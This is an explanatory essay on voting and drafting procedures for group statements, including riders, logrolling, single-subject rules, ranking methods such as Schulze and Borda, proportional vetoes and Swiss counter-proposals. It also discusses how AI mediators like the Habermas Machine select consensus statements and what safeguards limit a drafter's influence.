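Some consultations are designed to find agreement across different groups instead of a high overall vote. The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source platform on which participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each one. The software groups people who vote alike into clusters, and can then rank each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each cluster that agrees with it. With two clusters of equal size, a statement with 95% support in one and 45% in the other scores about 0.43. A statement with 66%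 support in both scores about 0.44, so it ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it overall.

Participants on Polis judge each statement separately, and nobody has a monopoly on writing them. But someone may later turn the top statements into a single text, and a convener could require a majority in each cluster to approve it. In the seven-person example, with the fallback at 1 and a drafter who wants 10, the result depends on where the clusters divide:

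| Lower cluster | Upper cluster | Furthest text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 7 |

All four divisions restrain the drafter more than a simple majority would. In the first, the participants at 2 and 3 make up a whole cluster, so each has a veto and the result is the same as under unanimity. Like any high threshold, the rule favours the fallback. Under the second division, if the fallback were at 3, no text beyond 3 could pass.

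Whoever draws the clusters therefore has some of the power that comes with setting the threshold. Sorting people by their votes with software is harder to manipulate than sorting them by hand, but the clusters still depend on which statements people voted on. A convener who starts the consultation with twenty statements about civics lessons may get clusters that differ on civics lessons but each contain both supporters and opponents of votes at 16. A few organised participants might also vote identically to form a cluster of their own. Fixing the method, the minimum cluster size and the starting statements in advance would limit both problems.

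A drafter can also win over a reluctant cluster with vague wording, and a higher threshold makes this more tempting. A convener should therefore check what each cluster thinks the text commits the council to.

### Rough consensus and who declares it

Other groups avoid counting votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, works by "rough consensus". The chair of a working group may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion, and then judges whether the group agrees. The chair is supposed to consider whether the group has dealt with the objections, not just how many people object. One person who spots a serious flaw can therefore hold up a proposal, and a proposal may go ahead despite many objections if the group has already answered them. Participants can appeal the chair's decision.

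This is attractive for a group statement because it stops a stubborn participant from blocking everything and makes the majority listen to good arguments. But engineers can often test whether an objection is right, whereas if the resident at 2 objects that 16-year-olds are too young to vote, there may be no agreed way to tell whether the others have answered the objection or ignored it.

The person who declares a consensus in effect chooses the threshold after seeing how people voted. In the example, five of the seven accept a text at 7, and a convener who wants 10 could call that "broad agreement". Six accept a text at 5, but a convener who prefers the fallback could point to the one objector and announce that the group is divided. An AI mediator that reports a consensus from predicted preferences has the same discretion, unless its instructions define "consensus".

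A text can meet a numerical threshold because some of its opponents have stopped participating. Suppose a text needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and seven participants would split four to three in favor. The text fails if everyone votes, but passes with 80% if two of the opponents have given up and left. Counting silence as agreement has a similar effect, because even when any objection can stop the text, people who are no longer paying attention won't object. A convener can avoid this by requiring approval from a set share of all participants, including those who don't vote.

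If a group wants someone to judge whether it has reached consensus, that person shouldn't be the drafter or the convener. The participants could choose a judge from among themselves at the start and allow appeals to the whole group. The judge could also publish the remaining objections alongside the text, in the objectors' own words, so that readers can decide how rough the consensus was.

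## Voting on the whole text or clause by clause

Even a unanimity rule can't keep an unwanted clause out of a text that people otherwise like. Suppose three residents vote on a statement about youth participation that has three clauses. Each resident values a youth council at +2, free buses to polling stations at +2, and a third clause, which the drafter wants, at −3. If the statement fails, nothing changes, which is worth 0.

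The whole text is worth +1 to each resident, so it passes 3–0. If the residents vote on each clause separately, they approve the council and the buses, reject the drafter's clause 3–0 and end up with +4 each.

A rider is an unpopular clause attached to a popular text, and a bundle is any set of clauses that people must accept or reject together. The drafter here could increase the rider's harm to 4 before the text became no better than having no text. The popular clauses lead people to accept a clause they dislike, as a bad fallback does in the seven-person example. Extra questions also strengthen a drafter who can keep redrafting, but a drafter using a rider needs to hold only one vote.

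Voting on each clause separately lets a group remove a rider, but the group can change a slanted clause, such as one at 9 in the seven-person example, only by amending its wording.

### Logrolling

Separate votes can also destroy a good compromise. Suppose each clause is worth +3 to one resident and costs each of the others 1.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
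| Clause A | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Clause B | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Clause C | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3–0 |

Logrolling means combining measures that would fail by themselves, so that the supporters of each also vote for the others. If the residents instead relied on promises to support each other's measures in separate votes, resident 1 would gain by voting against B and C once A had passed, and in a secret ballot nobody could prove it. A single vote on the whole text prevents this because A cannot pass without B and C.

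Logrolling helps here because each clause gives one resident more than the other two lose together. Suppose each clause made the other two residents lose 2 each instead of 1. A text containing only A and B would then leave residents 1 and 2 better off by 1 each and resident 3 worse off by 4. It would pass 2–1, although the three together would lose 2. A unanimity rule would block this text and still allow the useful compromise in the table.

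The legal scholar Michael Gilbert distinguishes riders from logrolling in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* and considers riders the greater threat. The examples support that view, since removing the rider would benefit everyone, while splitting the compromise would leave everyone worse off. But both texts pass 3–0 when voted on as a whole, because each is worth +1 to every resident, so the result doesn't show which one contains a rider.

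### Results that nobody chose

If three residents vote on three new clauses and each approves a different pair, all three clauses pass 2–1, although nobody voted for all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) call this the paradox of multiple elections. In one of their examples, 13 people vote on three questions, and the winning combination of answers is the only one of the eight possible that nobody chose.

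Brams and colleagues found a real case in about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, which listed 28 statewide propositions. No voter chose the county's winning side on all 28. This is not surprising, because there were over 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The results for three environmental bond measures are more telling. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

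A combination with no supporters isn't necessarily bad. Here, each resident gets their way on two of the three clauses, and if the clauses matter equally and don't affect each other, no other combination would beat this one in a vote.

The result is much worse if the clauses compete for the same money. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, describes three roommates who are considering a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. They like all three, but each privately thinks they can't afford everything. If each votes for a different pair, every item gets two of the three votes and they end up buying them all.

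### Clauses that depend on one another

The roommates' preferences are not separable, meaning that what a person wants on one question depends on what happens with another. The same chapter has an example about a college with too few parking spaces. Students vote on whether to double the price of a permit and whether to build a garage. Three students rank the possible results as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
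|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Higher price only | Garage only | Both | Neither |
| Mike | Garage only | Both | Higher price only | Neither |
| Pete | Neither | Garage only | Higher price only | Both |

If they vote on both proposals at once and each follows their first choice, both proposals fail 1–2. This is the worst result for Dave and Mike. Yet building only the garage would have beaten every other result head to head.

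Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that separate votes can even select a combination that every voter likes less than every other combination. They find that trading votes or voting on the questions one after another prevents this. If the students in the parking example vote on the higher price first, it fails, Dave and Mike then support the garage, and the best result wins. If they vote on the garage first, it fails and the higher price passes. Students who looked ahead would pass only the garage in either order.

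Voting on one question at a time can still produce a combination of outcomes that every voter ranks near the bottom. *Strategic Sequential Voting* shows that this can happen even when all voters look ahead perfectly and know each other's preferences. Changing the order of the questions can't always prevent it.

Lacy and Niou note that legislators can trade votes and respond to earlier results more easily than voters in a referendum can. A panel meeting in one room can do the same, but an online consultation that puts every clause to a vote at once is more like a referendum.

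### Single-subject rules

Citizens in 24 American states can put a proposed law or constitutional amendment to a statewide vote (Marshfield 2026, *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*). Many of these states have a single-subject rule, which limits each proposal to one subject, so a text that covers several subjects must be divided into separate proposals.

Marshfield traced the rule through 63 debates at state constitutional conventions, starting in 1837. States first applied it to their own legislatures, which spent much of their time on laws for particular people and places, such as divorces, company charters and grants to towns. By one estimate, such laws made up about 90% of those Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850. Legislators traded votes on them, and much of the harm fell on people outside the trade, such as resident 3 in the harmful version of the logrolling example.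 In 1912, states began applying the rule to citizens' proposals too.

It is hard to decide what counts as one subject. "Youth participation" could cover the voting age, bus fares and a youth council, but a subject could also be defined as narrowly as the voting age alone. Courts have enforced the single-subject rule more strictly since about 2000, and evidence suggests that judges' politics affect how they apply it.

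Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka studied 765 votes by appeal judges in 154 single-subject cases from 1997 to 2006. They classified judges by party and proposals as conservative or liberal, then compared how often judges upheld proposals that they were likely to agree with and ones that they weren't. *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011) gives the results:

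| Enforcement | States | Upheld when the judge probably agreed | Upheld otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | California, Washington | 88.3% | 80.6% |
| Strict | Colorado, Florida, Oregon | 83.2% | 41.1% |

The classification is crude, but the pattern remained after controlling for the length of the proposal and the level of the court. Hasen and Matsusaka add in *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) that the bias need not be deliberate.

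The content of the proposals also affects how judges rule. Gilbert, in *Does Law Matter?*, used surveys to measure how many subjects each proposal seemed to contain. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposal with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. So the rule does guide judges, but their own views have more influence when it gives no clear answer. A convener who rules on which clauses belong together would probably also be tempted to follow their own views, without a court's duty to explain the decision.

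Cooter and Gilbert, in *A Theory of Direct Democracy*, propose a more precise test, in which a court asks whether voters' support for one part depends on whether the other part becomes law. If it does, the two parts count as one subject. Otherwise, voters should decide them separately. This test would keep the parking proposals together and separate the rider from the youth council. But it would also break up the useful compromise, because each resident's opinion of clause A is the same whatever happens to B and C. Cooter and Gilbert would leave issues that need compromise to the legislature, but a citizens' panel has no legislature to do its bargaining.

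Marshfield is less worried about bundles. He cites research on referendum campaigns to argue that voters are good at judging whether a mixed proposal improves on the status quo, provided that both sides campaign. That may be true, but a rider can pass even when every voter judges correctly. The three residents are right that +1 is better than 0, but they still miss out on +4. Marshfield's suggestion that courts consider dividing an overloaded proposal into separate questions, instead of striking it from the ballot, is more useful for conveners.

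### Why an item veto is different

A line-item veto lets an executive cancel parts of a law and sign the rest. Most US governors have some version of this power over spending bills. Congress gave the president a similar power in 1996, and Bill Clinton used it to cancel 82 items in 1997. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. In comparisons between states, the veto has generally had little effect on total spending, although it can change which items survive.

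The item veto resembles clause-by-clause voting because it can remove a rider, but one person decides what to remove. Suppose the three residents pass their compromise 3–0 and resident 1 has an item veto. Resident 1 can strike B and C and keep A, which would have failed a separate vote. If the other two foresee this, they will reject the whole text, and everyone will get 0 instead of +1.

An item veto is even more dangerous if the drafter holds it. In the rider example, the drafter could cancel the youth council and the buses after the vote and leave the residents with only the clause they dislike.

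A council that promises to "consider" a panel's statement and then adopts the clauses it likes has much the same power. The panel can protect a compromise by stating that it supports certain clauses only as a package. That doesn't bind the council, but it makes it harder for the council to claim the panel's support for one of those clauses on its own.

### Who divides an AI-drafted statement

Whoever divides a text for voting can steer the result without writing any of the text. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023) tested how far this could go in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*. They used answers to a 2020 US election survey to create 1,000 imaginary committees of 31 people with opinions on 11 issues. An organiser who opposed the majority on every issue grouped the issues into bundles, and members voted for a bundle if they agreed with more of it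 than they disagreed with.

In all 1,000 committees, some grouping let the organiser win on most of the issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and in one committee ten. To find it, the organiser had to know everyone's opinion on every issue, and the model treated all issues as equally important. Random groupings did no such harm and were slightly better than nothing for the average committee. Jones and colleagues conclude that a group which already knows everyone's opinion on every issue should decide issue by issue. An AI mediator that predicts opinions well has much of the information the organiser needs, so it shouldn't also choose the groupings.

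Having a separate AI system divide the text would help, but its choices matter too. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes a system that splits people's contributions to a public consultation into single arguments, clarifies the wording and groups similar arguments. In one test, the researchers grouped the same original arguments twice, once using the clarified wording and once without it. An AI judge preferred the groups based on the clarified wording 90% of the time. The judge assessed how well organised the groups were, not whether they were fair, but the test shows that rewording a text before dividing it can change which points are grouped together.

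Participants could also write the clauses themselves. Finanser and Talmon (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, model a document in which anyone can propose a paragraph at any time and vote on the others. They tested it with AI agents playing citizens who were writing a city's climate policy. In one run with 20 agents, a paragraph needed 70% of the votes cast on it:

| Paragraph | For | Against | Result |
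|---|---|---|---|
| Create community gardens | 12 | 5 | Included |
| Keep current farming practices, with no new sustainability initiatives | 5 | 4 | Left out |
| Hold workshops on sustainable gardening | 3 | 0 | Included |

With a simple majority, the document would have promised community gardens and also ruled out new sustainability initiatives. Finanser and Talmon leave such contradictions to future work. The clause on workshops also passed with only three votes out of a possible 20, so a convener using this method would need to set a minimum turnout for each clause.

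A drafter can still tie provisions together when every clause gets its own vote. In the rider example, suppose the drafter's clause also contains the budget for the youth council and the buses. Both are worthless without that budget, so the residents choose between +1 with the clause and 0 without it, and they keep it 3–0. A definition can also link clauses. If the youth council is open to "eligible residents, as defined in clause 3", people who delete clause 3 no longer know who can join the council they approved. AI drafters may create such links by accident when they use phrases like "these measures" and "as described above" to make a text read smoothly.

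One safeguard is to require that each clause still make sense if every other clause fails. Where that isn't possible, the ballot should list which clauses depend on each other, and participants should vote on them together or one after another. A second AI model could read each clause on its own and list anything the clause relies on elsewhere in the text.

Riders can also appear in parts of the text that nobody votes on. A preamble might say that "16-year-olds are entitled to vote in every election" above a clause that asks only for a local trial. Participants may see the preamble as unimportant, but a council or newspaper could later quote it as the group's position. The title, preamble and summary therefore need a vote too, preferably after the group has settled the clauses.

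### A final vote on the reassembled text

Separate votes can produce a text that most participants would reject as a whole. In a simplified version of an example from Jones and colleagues, seven participants vote on a text with two parts. Three of them gain 2 from the first part and lose 3 from the second, three others lose 3 from the first and gain 2 from the second, and the seventh likes both. The whole text would fail 1–6, but each part would pass 4–3 on its own, so a drafter who wants both parts benefits from separate votes.

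This is a case of Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes the paradox as a result that leaves a majority less happy than if every issue had been decided the opposite way. A final vote on the reassembled text solves the problem here, because six of the seven participants would reject it.

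If everyone treats the clauses as equally important, the paradox can't occur when the winning sides average at least 75% of the vote, a condition that *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports. This is because most participants can oppose most of the clauses only if more than a quarter of all the individual votes are on the losing side. In June 2026, a residents' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, required 80% support for each of its proposals on the county's use of AI and approved 35 of more than 50, as Sanford reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (2026).

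A final vote can't fix every problem with voting clause by clause. In the parking example, both proposals fail in the separate votes, so nothing is left to put to a final vote. The roommates could use a final vote to cancel all three purchases, but each would rather have bought two. Combining the approved clauses carries the same risk as merging amendments, so the convener should publish the approved clauses unchanged next to the final text.

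A better final vote would let participants choose among the original text, a version with only the clauses that passed separately, and the fallback. In the rider example, the residents would choose the version without the rider, which is worth +4 to each of them instead of +1. In the useful logrolling example, no clause passes separately, so they would choose the original compromise.

A drafter can still get a rider passed by combining the two tactics. If the drafter attaches to the useful compromise a rider that makes each resident 0.5 worse off, the whole text still leaves each of them 0.5 better off, while separate votes would leave them with no gain. They would therefore accept the rider, unless someone could put the same compromise on the ballot without it.

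## Choosing among competing drafts

The rider in the last example passes because nobody else can put the compromise on the ballot without it. If a second drafter could offer the plain compromise, all three residents would choose it. Competition can also limit a drafter's advantage in the seven-person example, as long as the drafters want different things.

### How rivals move each other towards the median

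Suppose a second drafter wants 0. Each drafter submits one text, and the participants vote first between the two texts, then between the winner and the fallback at 1. The table shows what happens if each drafter keeps responding to the other's text.

| Text | Rival text that beats it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 4–3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4–3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4–3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4–3 |

No other text beats 5. If the drafters have to submit their texts at the same time, both can work this out beforehand and offer 5. The drafter who wants 10 would prefer a higher text, but any higher text would lose to 5.

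This result assumes that both drafters know where the median is. Suppose they know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6, and that each cares about the average position of the result. The drafters then offer 4 and 6, because a drafter who moved closer to the middle would lose more on position than they gained from a better chance of winning. A lone drafter with the same uncertainty would offer 7, so rivalry still helps.

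The drafters also need to be on opposite sides of the median. If both want 10, both can offer 9, and neither has a reason to go lower. If one wants 8 and the other 10, the group gets 8. Letting anyone submit a draft solves this problem, because a person who prefers 5 can put it on the ballot. Paying drafters a bonus for winning, as Tessler and colleagues did with their human mediators, might also work. Two drafters who cared mainly about the bonus would keep proposing lower numbers than each other until they reached 5.

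Participants have to understand what they are choosing between. Suppose one text is at 4, and the other is at 9 but reads as if it were at 5.5. The second text wins by four votes to three, but would lose by five to two if everyone read it correctly. The first text's drafter at least has a reason to point out what the second really commits the council to.

Competition is less reliable when drafts cover several questions, because whoever submits last can often beat the drafts already submitted. Having everyone submit at the same time removes that advantage but doesn't guarantee a result near the middle.

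### A menu from one drafter

Drafts don't really compete if one drafter wrote them all. Suppose the drafter who wants 10 offers texts at 8, 8.5 and 9. All seven participants like 8 best of the three, so they choose it unanimously and then ratify it by four votes to three. Five of them would have preferred 5, which the drafter didn't offer.

This drafter has given up a point, since a text at 9 would also have passed. A more careful drafter could offer texts at 9, 9.5 and 10. The participants would choose 9 unanimously and ratify it by the same four votes to three. The convener could then truthfully announce that the participants had unanimously chosen the text from three options.

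Adding drafts doesn't help if they all lie between 9 and 10. A single text at 5 from someone else would beat them all. To learn whether participants have a real choice, a convener should therefore ask who can add a draft rather than how many drafts there are.

### How the Habermas Machine picks a statement

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the two elections that the Habermas Machine uses to choose a statement. In the first, the preference model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidate drafts, and the system keeps only the winner. After four such rounds, the participants rank the four winners themselves. They therefore choose among only 4 of the 64 drafts, because the system has already discarded the other 60 based on predicted votes.

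Both elections use the Schulze method, which the voting theorist Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. It first compares every pair of texts, and a text that beats all the others wins. The method is more distinctive in how it resolves cycles.

Take the three texts from the earlier example of a cycle. A proposes a voting age of 16 in every election, B a trial in local elections and C no change. This time there are seven residents:

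| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Draft A beats draft B by 5–2, B beats draft C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories, and the strength of a route is the number of votes behind its weakest link. A's route to C through B has a strength of 5, because both links have five votes. C's direct win over A has a strength of only 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because A's direct win has a strength of 5 and B's route back through C has a strength of 4, so A wins overall.

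Routes can be longer when there are more texts. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 21 voters in which option d wins despite losing to c by 12–9. The route from d to c has three steps, as d beats b by 19–2, b beats a by 13–8, and a beats c by 14–7. The narrowest of these wins has 13 votes, one more than c's direct win over d.

Over 200 organisations, with more than four million members between them, use the method for elections in which people cast their own votes, according to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018, updated October 2026). In the Habermas Machine's first election, however, nobody votes. If the system wrongly assigns the ranking B, C, A to one resident in the example who would rank the texts A, B, C, the winner changes from A to B, and the residents would never know because they would see only B.

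A convener who calls this step an election should make clear that the votes are predictions. It would also be sensible to let participants see some of the discarded drafts or ask to have any of them added to the real ballot.

On the HABERMOLT platform, AI agents rank the statements, and a new statement starts in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders. However good a late draft is, it therefore starts out losing to any statement that most agents rank in the top half.

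Low and colleagues also used their two AI judges to compare different writers of the candidate statements and different ways of counting the rankings. The table shows how often each method beat a statement that a single model wrote directly from participants' opinions, counting only clear-cut comparisons.

| Who wrote the candidates, and how the rankings were counted | First judge | Second judge |
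|---|---|---|
| Participants' agents, Schulze method | 62% | 93% |
| Participants' agents, Bradley–Terry model | 57% | 88% |
| One central model, Bradley–Terry model | 24% | 36% |

The results depended heavily on who wrote the candidate drafts and only slightly on the counting method. But a set of drafts tied closely to each agent's own opinion did about as badly as the central model's, so letting participants' agents write the drafts may not be enough by itself. As in the test of prompts, no people judged the results.

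### What a drafter can exploit in a ranking

Even when the text at 5 is on the ballot, a drafter may be able to defeat it by adding other texts. How to do this depends on the voting method.

Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the text with the fewest first choices. Suppose the ballot has texts at 5 and 6, and 5 would win by four votes to three. A drafter who prefers 6 can get it chosen by adding a text at 3.9, which becomes the first choice of the participants at 2, 3 and 4. The text at 5 then has one first choice and is eliminated. In the last round, the participant at 5 prefers 6 to 3.9, so 6 wins by four votes to three.

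The Borda count gives a text one point for every text that a participant ranks below it. This makes near-duplicates useful to the drafter. Suppose the choice is between 5 and 8, and the drafter adds texts at 8.1 and 8.2. The participants at 2 to 6 rank 5 first, followed by 8, 8.1 and 8.2. Those at 7 and 8 rank 8 first, followed by 8.1, 8.2 and 5.

| Text | Points with two texts | Points with four texts |
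|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 8.1 | – | 9 |
| 8.2 | – | 2 |

Nobody has changed their mind about 5 and 8, but 8 now wins because the extra texts let the participants at 7 and 8 rank 5 further below 8. The result would then pass the ratification vote.

The Schulze method would still choose 5, which beats each of the other three by five votes to two. Tessler and colleagues chose a method that ignores clones so that very similar statements wouldn't split the vote. A clone is a text, such as an exact copy, that every voter ranks next to the original.

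The protection is weaker for texts that are similar but not identical. In the cycle above, C would beat A by four votes to three if B weren't on the ballot, but adding B makes A the winner. Five of the seven residents rank A and B next to each other, so B is nearly a copy of A. Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that with four or more options, the Schulze method and instant-runoff voting can both fail to provide this protection, however few voters separate the two near-copies. In one example, an option wins when its near-copy is also running, but if either withdraws, a different option beats the one that remains.

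The Schulze method can fail in these ways only when majority preferences form a cycle. If positions lie on one line and everyone ranks honestly, some text beats all the others, and removing a losing text can't change that. Delemazure also examined 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, along with Scottish elections and figure-skating results. The closer two options were to exact copies, the less likely removing one was to change the winner. So near-duplicates matter less under the Schulze method than under the Borda count, though a drafter who can predict rankings could search for the rare cases where a near-duplicate changes the winner.

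Participants can also create a cycle by ranking dishonestly. Suppose the texts are at 1.5, 5 and 6. With honest rankings, 5 wins under both the Borda count and the Schulze method. If the participants at 7 and 8 put 5 last, the Borda count chooses 6 over 5 by 8 points to 7, and the Schulze method gives a tie between them. If the participant at 6 does the same, the text at 6 wins under the Schulze method too. The three have made 1.5 appear to beat 5, although most of the group prefers 5.

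People can't directly misreport their rankings when a model predicts them, but they can exaggerate the opinions that the model reads. Drafters might also exploit preferences unrelated to the position a statement takes. Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected how participants ranked it, so a drafter could write their preferred statement at the most popular length and make the others too long or too short.

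### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees may not need to choose one text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method to produce a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. The method uses a language model to predict how much a person would like a given statement and to write the statement that a given group would like most.

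Their guarantee, called balanced justified representation, divides the participants as evenly as possible among the statements on the list. With *n* participants and *k* statements, a group of at least *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve a statement. The list fails if there is a text that every member of such a group rates at or above some level, while they all rate their assigned statements below that level.

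Suppose the seven participants want two statements. One at 3.5 could represent the people at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one at 7 could represent those at 6, 7 and 8. Nobody is more than 1.5 points from their assigned statement. If any four people propose another text, at least one of them will be 1.5 points or more from it, so no group of four has a valid complaint.

The guarantee covers every text that could be written, which makes it stronger than a vote on a fixed set of drafts. A list with statements at 8 and 9 would fail even if the drafter had offered nothing else. But the guarantee depends on the model finding the best text for each group. If the model never writes anything below 8, the procedure cannot reveal that 3.5 would have been better.

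Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, produced five statements, and assigned one to each of 100 new participants. Eighty-four of the new participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is encouraging, though people may find it easier to recognise their view in one of five statements than to accept a single text for everyone.

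In a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) allow for errors by the model, with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the errors grow. They also limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the space, so a reader is less likely to think the group was evenly split. Their system did better than four alternatives on each of four datasets, drawn from drug reviews and an online consultation about improving a city.

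If a council still wants one recommendation, whoever turns the list into a single text becomes the drafter.

### Giving minorities a proportional veto

Chooi and colleagues object to using the Schulze method to find common ground because it lets a narrow majority override everyone else. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the participants can block a draft if its members all prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and that set contains more than 70% of all the drafts. The core consists of the drafts that no group can block.

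More formally, suppose there are *n* participants and *m* drafts. A group of *t* people can block a text if they all prefer the same *r* drafts to it, and

*r*/*m* > 1 − *t*/*n*.

A simple way to find a text in the core is to have one more draft than there are participants and let each participant in turn strike out the draft they like least. Suppose seven participants have eight drafts, at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If they take turns from the lowest ideal to the highest, the draft at 6 remains, while the reverse order leaves the draft at 4. The order matters a little, but people at both ends can remove the drafts they dislike most.

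The weakness is that a drafter can increase a minority's power by writing more drafts for it. Suppose one draft is at 5 and the other seven are between 8 and 8.6. The participants at 7 and 8 both prefer all seven to the draft at 5, and either of them alone can block it. The draft at 8 is the last one left, whatever the order, while the Schulze method would have chosen the draft at 5.

Chooi and colleagues defend counting similar drafts separately. They imagine an AI system that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, a method that ignores copies will choose the insult. Under the proportional veto, the minority can block it. They accept that counting copies makes the source of the drafts crucial, and suggest generating each draft from the perspective of a randomly chosen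 participant. In the seven-person example, this would prevent the drafter from filling the list with texts near 8, as long as the model represented each participant accurately.

They tested several voting methods on political questions with 100 AI-simulated voters and 100 statements per topic. Each method saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then measured roughly what share of the voters they would have to ignore before no group could block the winning text. On abortion, the averages were:

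| Method | Share of voters to ignore |
|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.1% |
| Borda count | 0.8% |
| Schulze method | 1.1% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 2.0% |
| A statement picked at random | 6.1% |
| Most first choices | 8.7% |

As expected, the veto method did best on a measure designed around vetoes, and the Schulze method came close. On all six topics, picking the text with the most first choices did worse than picking one at random.

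The gaps were much wider when an AI model wrote the common-ground statement itself for a group of simulated conservatives. On abortion, a model that had read 20 of the group's statements scored 23% (lower is better), compared with 18% for a random statement from the group and 0.1% for the veto method. Choosing among the group's own drafts protected it from the writer's assumptions about what people generally agree on. Real conservatives might have reacted differently from these AI personas.

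Newer versions adjust how much power minorities have. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) studies rules ranging from more majority power to more minority protection. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026) proposes a rule that lets a majority block any text it disapproves of. For groups of up to half the participants, the rule gives *t* people out of *n* a veto power of *t*/(*n* − *t*). Two people out of seven would have 40%, compared with 29% under the proportional rule, so small groups gain only a little.

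These methods all choose among finished drafts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead accounts for fairness as the model chooses each piece of text. Its search favours the participant who would be least satisfied, and the resulting statements did better for that person than statements generated without such a search. This could produce better drafts, but participants would have to trust the system's estimate of who is least satisfied.

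### Switzerland's counter-proposals

Switzerland has a procedure that lets voters choose between two competing texts. Citizens can propose a constitutional amendment through a popular initiative, and parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Under the constitution, which International IDEA publishes in English, voters can approve both and indicate in a third question which one they prefer if both pass.

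The seven-person example shows why the right to approve both matters. Suppose the initiative is at 7, the counter-proposal is at 4 and the current law is at 1. If participants could approve only one, those at 6, 7 and 8 would support the initiative, those at 3, 4 and 5 would support the counter-proposal, and the one at 2 would reject both. Neither proposal would get four votes, so the law would stay at 1. If participants can approve both, the initiative gets five votes and the counter-proposal gets six. The counter-proposal then wins the third question by four votes to three.

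Constitutional amendments in Switzerland need the support of both the people and the cantons (regional states), and the two can disagree on the third question. When they do, each text's percentage of the popular vote is added to its percentage of the cantons, and the text with the higher total takes effect. If the initiative had 52% of the people and 40% of the cantons, its total would be 92, and the counter-proposal would win with 48% and 60%, a total of 108.

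Parliament has the advantage of writing second. Suppose it wants to stay at 1, but the initiative is at 8 and would pass on its own. Parliament can offer 2.5. Both texts pass, and the counter-proposal wins the third question by four votes to three. The initiative's sponsors could have prevented this by proposing 5. The prospect of a counter-proposal therefore gives them a reason to be moderate, but parliament faces no similar pressure once it has seen their text.

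Parliament also advises voters on how to choose. Under the law reproduced in International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass*, it may recommend accepting both texts, but it must then recommend its own in the third question. Voters therefore know that the advice comes from the drafter of one of the texts.

A convener could use the same ballot for group statements, with one question on each draft and another on which should win if both pass. To avoid giving the second drafter the advantage parliament has, the convener could collect both drafts before publishing either, or let participants add a third after reading them. With three drafts, participants would have to rank them in the last question.

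## Rotating, random and multiple drafters

Competing drafts protect a group only if the drafters want different things, so the choice of drafters matters. A convener can change who holds the drafter's power by letting people take turns or by drawing a drafter by lot, or can make drafters compete for votes by commissioning several drafts at once.

### Drawing drafters by lot

Suppose the convener draws one of the seven participants at random to write the text, with the fallback at 1. Whoever wins the draw can write their own ideal and pass it, because a majority accepts anything between 1 and 9. The result averages 5, but its average distance from 5 is

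(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/7 = 1.71.

The outside drafter who wants 10 gets a result 4 points from the median. Choosing a participant by lot to draft does better, mainly because the participants' ideals lie on both sides of the median. A lot among three outsiders who want 9, 9.5 and 10 would still produce a result of 9.

Now suppose the convener draws three different participants, each submits their ideal text, and the group chooses by majority. The text nearest to 5 wins. Of the 35 possible trios, 15 include the participant at 5, 16 include someone at 4 or 6 but not 5, and in the other 4 the closest participant is at 3 or 7. The winning text's average distance from 5 is therefore (16 × 1 + 4 × 2)/35 = 0.69.

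| Drafters drawn | Average distance from 5 | Chance of a result 2 or more points away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 11% |
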